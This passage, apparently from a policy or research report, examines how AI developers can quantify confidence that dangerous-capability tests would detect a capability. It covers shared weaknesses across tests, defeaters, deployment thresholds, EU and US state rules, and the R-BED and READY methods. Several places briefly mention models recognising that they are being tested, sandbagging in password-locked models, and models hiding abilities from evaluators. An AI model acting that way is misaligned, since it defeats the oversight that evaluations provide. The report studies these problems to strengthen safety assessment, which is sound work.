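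Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage over human experts. But all 50 copies have the same training, so they can easily make the same mistake. The weighting also favours copies that change their answers least between rounds, whereas Cooke's method favours experts who have been right before. Newer models may well forecast better, but a good record on world events wouldn't show that they can judge an AI evaluation.

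### Exposed disagreement or false precision

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that vague words hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, for which decision makers understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage is much harder to disprove than a prediction of a tenfold increase. SaferAI's results partly support the argument, because without numbers nobody would have known that the experts disagreed mainly about quantities, or that one of them had given an estimate below the baseline.

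Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, argue the opposite. They examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of them based on Bayesian networks, and found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. In one network, they lowered confidence that the engineers had identified all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

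Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the input numbers. For ten of the twelve methods, the proposers reported no empirical test. One of the remaining two relied on an experiment with 31 students, and the other on a survey that asked 21 experts whether they thought the method would be accurate. Graydon and Holloway warn that people may trust a calculated figure more than a verbal judgement even when it has no more support.

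Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't work against their method. However, their method also needs experts to supply probabilities. They accept that numbers can mislead, citing the Challenger space shuttle as an example. Engineers had serious doubts about a seal in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that using a range of values instead of a single number prevents false precision. Ranges help, but they are also matters of opinion, and the SaferAI experts varied greatly in how well their ranges reflected disagreement with their colleagues. A method also needs to do more than give the same answer each time. Graydon and Holloway point out that always reporting "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatable answers from the language-model panel would not be enough either.

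Numbers are therefore easier to justify in the tables than as a final score. An outsider can find a wrong entry in a published table, as with Bloomfield and Rushby's 30%, but a single score doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A developer can preserve that disagreement by calculating a separate result from each expert's numbers. SaferAI's simulations do something similar by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert.

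In the first example, the model has a 30% chance of being capable before testing. Suppose three experts estimate that the test detects 90%, 70% and 50% of capable models, respectively. After a negative result, the chance that the model is capable is 4.1%, 11.4% or 17.6%, depending on whose estimate is used. Averaging their detection rates would give 11.4%, which looks precise but hides the disagreement. The three results show that the experts still need to settle how good the test is, perhaps by trying it on models known to have the capability.

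## Combining tests that share weaknesses and allowing for gaps

The three experts disagreed about a single test, but developers usually run several. Further negative results add less evidence if the tests could all miss a capability for the same reason.

### Five negative results

This example again uses invented numbers. A model has a 30% chance of being capable, and the developer runs five tests. Each test comes back negative 25% of the time if the model is capable and 95% of the time if it is not. All five come back negative.

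If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

(0.25/0.95)⁵ = 0.00126

The odds that the model is capable fall from 0.43 to 0.00054, which is a probability of about 0.05%.

Now suppose the tests have a shared weakness, such as poor elicitation in all five or a model that recognises every one of them as a test. The developer adds a node for it, with an arrow to each result. If the model is capable, there is a 10% chance that this weakness makes all five tests miss together. Otherwise, they work as before:

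P(five negatives if capable) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25⁵ = 0.101

P(five negatives if not capable) = 0.95⁵ = 0.774

The likelihood ratio is now 0.13, and the chance that the model is capable is 5.3%, nearly a hundred times the earlier figure. Adding the node also makes each test slightly worse by itself, but that doesn't explain the increase, because the chance is still 5.3% if the developer adjusts the numbers so that each test alone still misses 25% of capable models.

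Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness. If the model is capable despite the five negatives, there is a 99% chance that the shared weakness hid the capability. Doubling each test's own miss rate to 50% would raise the risk from 5.3% to only 6.6%, while doubling the probability of the shared weakness would raise it to 10%. Lin and Dinh's average would give the same score with or without the weakness.

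More tests of the same kind don't help much either:

| Negative results | Chance of capability if tests are independent | With the shared weakness | With the shared weakness and no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | 10.7% | 4.1% |

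The last column levels off at 4.1%, because a capable model always has at least a 10% chance of passing unnoticed. Unlimited tests with no false alarms therefore give the same result as the single test in the first example, which detects 90% of capable models.

The third column falls and then rises. A harmless model sets off a false alarm in 5% of tests, so it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 tests without one. A capable model protected by the shared weakness never sets off an alarm. A very long clean record is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the tests.

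Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give a general rule for what a further piece of evidence adds. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence so far and E₂ the new evidence, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

New evidence supports the claim most strongly when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the earlier evidence. After four negatives in the example, the chance of a fifth is 97% if the model is capable and 95% if it is not, so a fifth negative provides almost no information about which is true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence instead, such as an automated analysis of the code when software has passed its tests.

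The AI developer could replace one of the five tests with one that the weakness doesn't affect. If the weakness is poor elicitation, for instance, a separate team could run the new test with its own tools. Even if the new test also misses 25% of capable models, five negatives would now leave a 1.4% chance that the model is capable, which is lower than any number of the original tests could achieve.

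### Two-part safety arguments

Engineers who build safety-critical software have long tried to protect themselves by combining different kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to not putting all your eggs in one basket. A British defence standard, for example, suggested supporting a safety claim with both a logical proof and statistical testing.

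Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network to find out how much formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification, adds to a long series of tests without a failure. Together, the two parts form an argument that a safety system will fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

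Both parts depend on the specification. If it is wrong, the verification compares the software with the wrong standard, and the oracle that checks the test results is more likely to be wrong too. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never detects a failure and that any software passes verification against a wrong specification.

In one of their examples, 4,602 tests without a failure leave a 12% chance that the claim is false, and verification alone also leaves 12%. Together they leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two 12% chances would have given 1.4%.

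In another example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right and tend to be wrong together. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding verification lowers it only to 6.2%.

The tendency of the specification and the oracle to be wrong together can matter more than anything else in the network. In a version with perfect verification and a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, the doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong. It rises to 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

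#### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which extra favourable evidence makes the claim less likely. In this one, both parts of the argument succeed:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Passing the tests and passing verification each raise confidence on their own, but adding verification to the tests lowers it by about three percentage points. These numbers assume an imaginary expert who thinks that a system has less than a 1% chance of being perfect, and that verification against a correct specification would catch nearly every imperfect system. A pass is therefore very unlikely if the specification is right and certain if it is wrong, so passing verification raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04% after the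 tests to 3.7%. In nearly all of those cases the oracle is also wrong, which makes the clean test record weak evidence.

Even without any verification, passing tests can lower confidence in a claim. In another example, the expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure and ends up 67% confident. The expert expected that, if the specification was right, the system would fail about once in 2,500 tests. That rate would satisfy the claim, but it would also produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. Because there were none, the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

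Littlewood and Wright found these examples by computer search, and they doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs involved. Their pessimistic assumptions may also exaggerate the effect. They found no case in which adding tests to a supportive verification lowered confidence. They also prove that failure-free tests can never lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system never fails.

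Still, they had to work through the algebra to explain these results, and they warn that someone who just fills in the tables and reads off the answer could miss them. An AI developer could see the same effect if a strong model scores zero on questions that weaker models sometimes answer correctly. The developer should then check the grader and the test environment before treating the zero as reassuring.

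### What conservative Bayesian inference can guarantee

All of these networks need a complete set of probabilities. An expert may be able to defend only one, such as "I am 70% sure that the model can't do this at all." Conservative Bayesian inference takes that one probability and assumes the worst about the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops the formal basis for such claims.

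Bloomfield and Rushby use aircraft to show why prior confidence in a system matters. Critical failures must happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, which would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* without failing. But if engineers were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect about 10 × *n* further hours without a critical failure.

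The same reasoning works for an AI test. Suppose the expert is 70% sure that the model's success rate is zero and says nothing about the other 30%. The model then fails 59 independent attempts. If its success rate in the other 30% of cases is *q*, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is:

0.3 × (1 − q)⁵⁹ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − q)⁵⁹]

The conservative answer uses the *q* that makes this largest. The worst case is usually an intermediate success rate, because a model with a high rate would probably have succeeded already and one with a very low rate will probably keep failing.

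| Further attempts | Highest possible chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% |
| 59 | 8.9% |
| 590 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 30% |

This guarantee is useful against an attacker who can make only a few attempts, but it gives no protection against one with unlimited attempts, because a model with a tiny success rate would also have failed all 59 tests. The 30% chance that the model has some ability therefore doesn't have to drop at all.

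As with the 59-run rule, the guarantee holds only under the conditions of the test. If a shared weakness hid the ability in all 59 attempts, an attacker without that weakness could succeed on the first try. Conservative Bayesian inference protects a developer against a wrong guess about how success rates are distributed, but not against a test that can't register a success.

Someone also has to justify the starting figure. For aircraft, engineers can base the 95% on a careful development process and formal checks of the software. They can also start with a claim about the first few months and the first few planes, then extend it as flying hours accumulate. An AI developer could extend a claim this way only while the deployed system stays the same.

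### Turning a known gap into a node or a defeater

A shared weakness affects tests that the developer has run, while a gap is something that none of the tests covers. Suppose someone releases a new hacking tool after the five tests, and the developer thinks that 5% of capable models could carry out an attack only with that tool.

The developer can add this gap to the network as another node. All five tests can now miss a capable model in two ways, with a combined probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. The chance that the model is capable rises from 5.3% to 7.5%. The developer could then run a sixth test that includes the tool. If it catches 75% of the models that need the tool, and has the same false-alarm rate and shared weakness as the others, a negative result would lower the chance that the model is capable to 6.1%.

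The other option is to record the gap as a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases, Assurance 2.0, has a procedure for this. A reviewer attaches the doubt to the claim that it threatens, in this case the claim that the five tests would reveal the capability. The developer then turns the doubt into a specific statement, such as "With the new tool, the model can complete attacks that it otherwise fails", and investigates it. There are three acceptable outcomes:

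- The developer shows that the statement is false and keeps the evidence for later reviewers.
- The statement is true, so the developer changes the argument or the system.
- The statement is true or may be true, but the developer shows that the risk is negligible and openly accepts it as a "residual doubt".

Until one of these happens, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main one. An open defeater therefore stops the assessment, whereas a network with a 5% node for the tool still produces a score.

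#### Finding and counting defeaters

Developers have a motive to overlook defeaters, because they want their safety case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism, first within the team, then by other specialists in the company and finally by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outside reviewers likewise marked up that safety case's argument with a list of defeaters.

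Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist for cyber safety cases. Some of its questions concern logic, such as whether "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims that support it. Others concern bias, such as whether the developer chose an unusually hard task to stand in for the real one, which would make the model more likely to fail.

Some researchers have proposed counting defeaters instead of calculating a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a measure that reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. A safety case with seven of its eight defeaters resolved would score 7|8. The score is easy to check, but it doesn't specify how much resolving a defeater should raise confidence, and it treats a trivial defeater the same as a fatal one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield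 and Rushby, 2020) ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

### Resolving doubts before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to deal with every defeater before they assign a probability to the argument, because a calculation can hide a serious flaw, as Graydon and Holloway found with averages. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under their method a weak but essential part would fail the logical review, so nobody would go on to calculate a probability.

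Proponents of Assurance 2.0 suspect that other methods go wrong because they use probability both to check whether an argument holds together and to measure how strongly to believe it. Assurance 2.0 makes the first check a yes-or-no judgment. Only arguments that pass get a number for how strongly to believe them, which developers can use to compare arguments or decide where more evidence would be worth gathering.

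This order makes sense for any flaw a developer can fix. If a tool in the test environment is broken, the developer should repair it and rerun the test instead of adding a node with a 10% chance that the tool mattered.

The order is harder to follow for doubts that nobody can settle. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no credible new information would change the decision, which is a very high standard. They also write that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Their 2024 paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls and leaves AI to other work. Nobody has that understanding of a large language model. A developer usually can't prove that its model isn't hiding an ability, and a 10% chance of a shared weakness is far too high to accept as negligible.

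By this standard, the claim that the five tests would reveal the capability is unsupported, and a safety case should not present the 5.3% as a measure of confidence. A developer can still use the figure to help decide what to do next, as long as they report that the defeater is unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues point out that accepting a residual doubt requires assessing its risk, but nobody can properly assess the risk from a kind of attack that nobody has foreseen. A developer might respond by promising to monitor for new attacks after release, but the monitoring may miss some, which leaves another residual doubt that is just as hard to assess.

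### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

Small doubts add up even when an argument has no unresolved defeaters. Barrett and colleagues show this with a fragment of a cyber safety case. The claim is that if someone uses AI for a new type of attack, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
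- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting one.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

Each of the three claims has evidence and a "side-claim", a condition that must hold for the evidence to support the claim. These make six parts, and the seventh is the side-claim that the three claims together are enough to establish the main claim. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident a developer would need to be in each part to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They assumed equal confidence, *p*, in all seven parts and used two methods.

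The product method multiplies the seven probabilities together:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven chances of being wrong and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, because the parts depend on how people and organisations will behave and on AI systems that nobody fully understands. When they tried lower confidence figures, invented for illustration, the product method gave only about 20% confidence in the fragment. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

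A complete safety case has many more parts than this fragment, so each part would need even higher confidence. For a severe risk, 95% may also not be enough. But both methods assume that the main claim fails if any part fails, so a thorough argument with more parts tends to score lower than a careless one with fewer. Barrett and colleagues note that the requirement could be less strict if several different lines of evidence supported the same claim.

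Only the product assumes independence, although they write that both methods do. Adding the doubts gives a safe lower limit on overall confidence however the parts are related. This limit is exact when no two parts can be wrong at once, which is the worst case for this kind of argument. At the other extreme, if the seven parts could only be wrong together, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

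Shared causes therefore have opposite effects in the two examples. The monitoring argument holds only if every part works, so for any given confidence in the parts, it is more likely to hold if their failures coincide. Coinciding failures make the five tests much less likely to detect a problem, because detection takes only one test that works.

#### Different formulas for different arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods but no longer recommend them for general use, because the methods don't account for why an argument has several parts. In their 2025 report, they give a separate formula for each common pattern. They also re-examine the monitoring example and conclude that the product is right for it, because each step depends on the one before and the later steps are defined on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. The 99.3% result therefore still holds for this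 fragment.

When two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts instead. If testing gives 95% confidence and analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%.

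That is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The formula gives no credit at all if the two kinds of evidence turn out to share a weakness, although the tests would still be worth something. If the developer falls back on the tests in those cases, the confidence is:

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network when the parts of an argument depend on one another in complicated ways. Five tests with a shared weakness are a simple case of this. They add that a person has to draw the network, because the diagram of a safety argument doesn't show these dependencies.

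### An allowance for unknown gaps

Someone has to think of a gap before it can become a node or a defeater. A developer can still add a node for everything that nobody has thought of. It works like the other two nodes, as one more way for a capable model to pass all five tests unnoticed. With the 10% shared weakness and the 5% gap for the new tool, the results are:

| Allowance for unknown gaps | Chance that the model is capable |
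|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 1% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% |

The five results can't show which row is right, because a capable model that the tests miss due to an unknown gap produces the same five negatives as a harmless model that sets off no false alarms.

A developer can also make the allowance outside the network, in case the network itself is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

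overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the developer is 90% confident in the original network, which gave 5.3%, and would otherwise go back to the initial 30%. The overall figure is 0.9 × 5.3% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.8%. Even if the network had given 0%, the overall figure would be 3%. The 90% is a guess, as are the allowances in the table.

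As a rough check, a developer could count how often earlier negative results turned out to be wrong for reasons nobody had listed. Few such cases are on record, though, and the count would leave out any capability that is still undiscovered.

Another check uses a method from ecology for estimating animal populations. Two teams search for gaps separately. If one finds 12, the other finds 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain to be found. But this assumes that the teams' findings are independent. Two teams with similar training will tend to find the same gaps and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't estimate how likely any gap is to hide a capability.

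In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues ask only whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, and they suggest a plan for monitoring them. A developer who also wants a number can publish the result with and without the allowance, for example 9.5% and 7.5%. Readers who think 5% is too low can substitute their own figure.

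## Turning the score into a deployment decision

A developer that puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 7.5% or 9.5% still has to decide whether to release the model. The decision depends on how much good the release would do and how much harm the model could cause if it has the capability.

### A limit on the remaining doubt

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability after all the tests. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model that lacks it, and L the average loss from releasing a model that has it. Holding the model back gains nothing and costs nothing. The expected value of a release is then:

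(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive only if:

p < B/(B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the limit is 1%. The model with five negative results passes if the developer treats the tests as independent, because *p* is then about 0.05%, but fails if the developer accounts for the tests' shared weakness, which raises *p* to 5.3%.

At the 5.3% given by one version of the network, the developer should release the model only if L is less than about 18 times B. At the 0.05% given by the other, the limit rises to about 1,850 times B. If L falls between these two limits, adding one node to the network reverses the decision.

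One problem with the rule is that the limit on *p* rises with the benefit of the release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If L is $1 billion, a limit of 1% corresponds to a benefit of about $10 million. For a release worth $100 million, the limit would be 9.1%, so the model would pass even with the shared weakness. For a release worth $1 billion, the limit would be 50%. A regulator who finds that unacceptable could cap *p* regardless of the benefit.

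### What would settle the five-test example

With the limit at 1%, the developer can work backwards to find how small the shared weakness must be. The odds after testing must be at most 0.01/0.99, and the odds before testing were 0.3/0.7. A harmless model has a 77.4% chance of five negatives, so the chance of five negatives from a capable model must be at most:

(0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.3/0.7) × 0.774 = 1.8%

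Ordinary bad luck in all five tests accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of this, so the probability of a shared weakness must be below about 1.7%, instead of the 10% in the example.

To show this, the developer could take models known to have the capability, run all five tests on each and check whether the weakness ever hides it. If it never does, the number of independent trials needed for 95% confidence is:

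n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0173) ≈ 172

One miss would raise the required number of trials to 273. Even a very good set of tests could easily fail this check. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have only an 18% chance of completing 172 trials without a miss.

The decision rule requires fewer clean trials because it uses the average estimate of the weakness rather than a cautious upper limit. If the original 10% counts as one miss in ten earlier trials, another 48 clean trials would lower the estimate to one in 58, or 1.7%. An outside reviewer might still insist on 172 clean trials, because the developer chose the original 10%.

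Nobody seems to have run trials like these. Nobody could run them yet for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, because no model seems to have crossed it. Several models can now complete simulated cyberattacks, but far fewer than 172, and they come from a handful of companies.

Researchers could make more cases by training password-locked models like those in the sandbagging study. However, 172 versions of four original models might all respond to elicitation in much the same way. If they count as four independent trials, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above 53%.

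The trials also have a selection problem, because researchers only know that a model has a capability if some test or user has brought it out. A capability that every current method misses would be left out, so the trials would tend to make the methods' shared weakness look smaller than it is.

### When another test is worth running

New tests that avoid the weakness are a cheaper option. Suppose a separate team builds one with the same error rates as the original five, missing 25% of capable models and falsely flagging 5% of harmless ones. A negative result would lower *p* from 5.3% to 1.4%, which is still above the limit, and a positive result would raise *p*. The developer would hold the model back either way, so this test helps the decision only if it leads to another test.

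Two such tests, independent of each other, are worth a good deal. If both come back negative, *p* falls to 0.4% and the developer can release the model. There is an 86% chance of that happening. Taking account of the capable models that would still slip through, the value of running both tests is:

0.855 × B − 0.0033 × 99B ≈ 0.53B

The first term is the benefit from harmless models that pass both tests, and the second is the loss from capable models that pass both. With a benefit of $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay about $5.3 million for both tests. It can save money by running the tests one at a time and stopping if the first is positive.

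This calculation also helps to choose tests. Ten more tests that share the original weakness could never bring *p* below 1%, so they are worth nothing here.

### What the European code asks for

None of the main rules for advanced AI requires a developer to calculate *p* or to state how likely its tests are to find a dangerous capability.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

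Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate". They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable after they allow for a safety margin.

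The margin must take into account weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Both concern adequacy and calibration, so a developer could use a Bayesian network to justify its margin. But the code sets no minimum margin, and nobody has much of a historical record.

The code also asks for good tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires elicitation to match what likely misusers could do, for example by adjusting tools, fine-tuning and computing budgets. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reviewer could use these samples to spot a broken tool or a careless grader, which would not show up in a summary score.

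### State laws and company frameworks

US state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write down their own rules and follow them. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach. New York amended its law in March 2026 to follow California's closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

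Under the RAISE Act, a large developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes how it assesses them. It reviews the assessments before deploying a model and publishes a summary of the results. The law defines the size of a catastrophe in numbers, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California lawmakers had planned audits for 2030 but removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

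The companies' frameworks therefore matter, but they rarely use probabilities. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others in January 2026. The few numbers they found describe attacks or damage. The AI company Magic, for example, looks for a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. xAI counts more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic.

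A draft of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. None of the thresholds they list includes a minimum probability that a test will detect a model that has crossed it.

### Who chooses the numbers

A company that calculates its own score also chooses most of the inputs. Suppose it would bear only a tenth of the loss from an attack, and the victims would bear the rest. If it counted only its own share, it would compare a benefit of B with a loss of 9.9B, which gives a limit of 9.2%. It would then release the model at 5.3%, although the release has a large expected loss for society.

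The company could also keep the 1% limit and lower its estimate of the shared weakness from 10% to 1.5%, which brings *p* down to 0.9%. The five negative results can't show that the lower estimate is wrong. As with the nuclear researchers' claim to have reduced expected loss, greater confidence improves the result whether or not it is justified.

New York's penalties may discourage companies from publishing numbers. The state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company promises a 98% detection rate, someone could show that it fell short, so promising "rigorous testing" is much safer. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might well include an optimistic guess about a shared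 weakness.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the limit. American nuclear regulators wrote the maximum cladding temperature into their rule, so companies can dispute how the temperature is calculated but not the limit. An AI regulator could set the highest acceptable *p* and require developers to register their starting probabilities before testing.

#### What outsiders would check

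The EU code requires developers to use independent outside evaluators unless they have already shown that their model is about as safe as a safe reference model, or can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). After release, developers must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

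The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes an approach closer to financial auditing. Under the Senate's version of the bill, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran all five tests it promised without checking whether one flaw could invalidate all five. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

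An audit would be more useful if the company's framework included a detection rate. The auditor could then check that number against evidence, and would soon discover if there was no evidence for it.

### When a score expires

A score describes the system and the attackers at the time of testing. Suppose the developer runs the two extra tests, both are negative, and it releases the model with *p* at 0.4%. If new tools and techniques give a harmless system a 0.1% chance of becoming capable each month, *p* passes 1% in the seventh month. The developer could then repeat its tests with the latest tools, or withdraw the model.

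A yearly review would be too late in the five-test example. The EU code requires developers to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think those frameworks are no longer adequate. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. Here, those conditions could include a new hacking tool or a cheaper way to fine-tune the model.

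New York requires a yearly review too, and a new report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. The developer decides what counts as substantial. Several small updates could therefore, without triggering a new report, make a system very different from the version the developer tested.

### R-BED

Some recent proposals do not use a single score. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) assigns each claim about an AI system one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit is within a threshold the developer chose before testing.

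Eight rules turn the statuses into a decision to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, fix the problem or stop. One rule bars full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Another allows a restricted release in that situation only if a tested control outside the model blocks the route to harm.

In the five-test example, nobody has run the 172 trials. The claim that the tests would reveal the capability is therefore unresolved, and the developer can't deploy the model fully. The decision rule gives the same answer at 5.3%, but reaching it this way doesn't require anyone to guess the size of the shared weakness.

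Srivastava uses the example of an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The testers force it to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and none goes through. That isn't enough, because the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 13.7%, above the 10% threshold. The company then adds a separate authorisation check, and an independent reviewer records no successes in 60 attempts, which lowers the top of the interval to 6%. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use that it never issues an unauthorised refund.

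The statuses can still depend on whether the assessor uses a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval. Srivastava's figure of 29 clean trials for a 10% threshold is correct for a one-sided limit, but the two-sided intervals in the refund example would require 36. An agent with 30 clean trials could therefore be "supported" under the one-sided method and "unresolved" under the two-sided one.

R-BED also handles changes to the system. Each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. Evidence becomes invalid after a major change to a component it critically depends on, while a smaller change requires a new test or just a review. For the most serious risks, the suggested maximum authorisation is 90 days. The method doesn't yet account for the combined effect of many small changes.

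R-BED doesn't calculate a score, so it can't compare the sizes of different doubts. A 2% chance of a shared weakness and a 40% chance would both leave the claim unresolved, and the method can't show which extra test would be worth running. It also doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against a prohibited harm, which some people will consider a strength. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions or whether different reviewers would assign the same statuses. A record can also satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

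### READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask whether an AI agent and the people supervising it are reliable enough together. In their main example, agents audit hospital records and state how confident they are in each answer. The hospital accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician, so:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

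If the hospital accepts 70% of answers, 80% of which are right, and clinicians get 90% of the rest right, overall reliability is 83%.

The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose the confidence level at which a clinician steps in, then tested that rule unchanged on the other half. An agent qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability meets the target. To reach a target of 76%, an agent with 72.8% accuracy needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while one with 72.5% accuracy needed them to review 29.6%.

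A developer of dangerous-capability evaluations could borrow the split between the two sets of cases. If it improves its elicitation using some models known to have a capability, it should measure the detection rate on other models with that capability. Otherwise the elicitation method may work well only on the models used to improve it. Chatrath and colleagues also require new cases if anyone changes the rule after seeing the results.

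The 90% success rate for clinicians is an assumption, because the researchers didn't have clinicians review every case that the rule would have sent them. They therefore report the lowest clinician success rate at which each agent would still qualify. That rate and the 1.7% limit on the shared weakness are both conditions that must hold for the decision to be right, but neither is claimed to hold.

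In its basic form, READY doesn't cover rare disasters. It measures average success over many ordinary cases, so an agent that does well on nearly all of them could still fail catastrophically on one. Developers can add a separate limit on severe losses, but they would need evidence about rare events. The method also requires hundreds of cases with known answers, which are available from hospital records but not from dangerous-capability evaluations.

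### Staged release with monitoring

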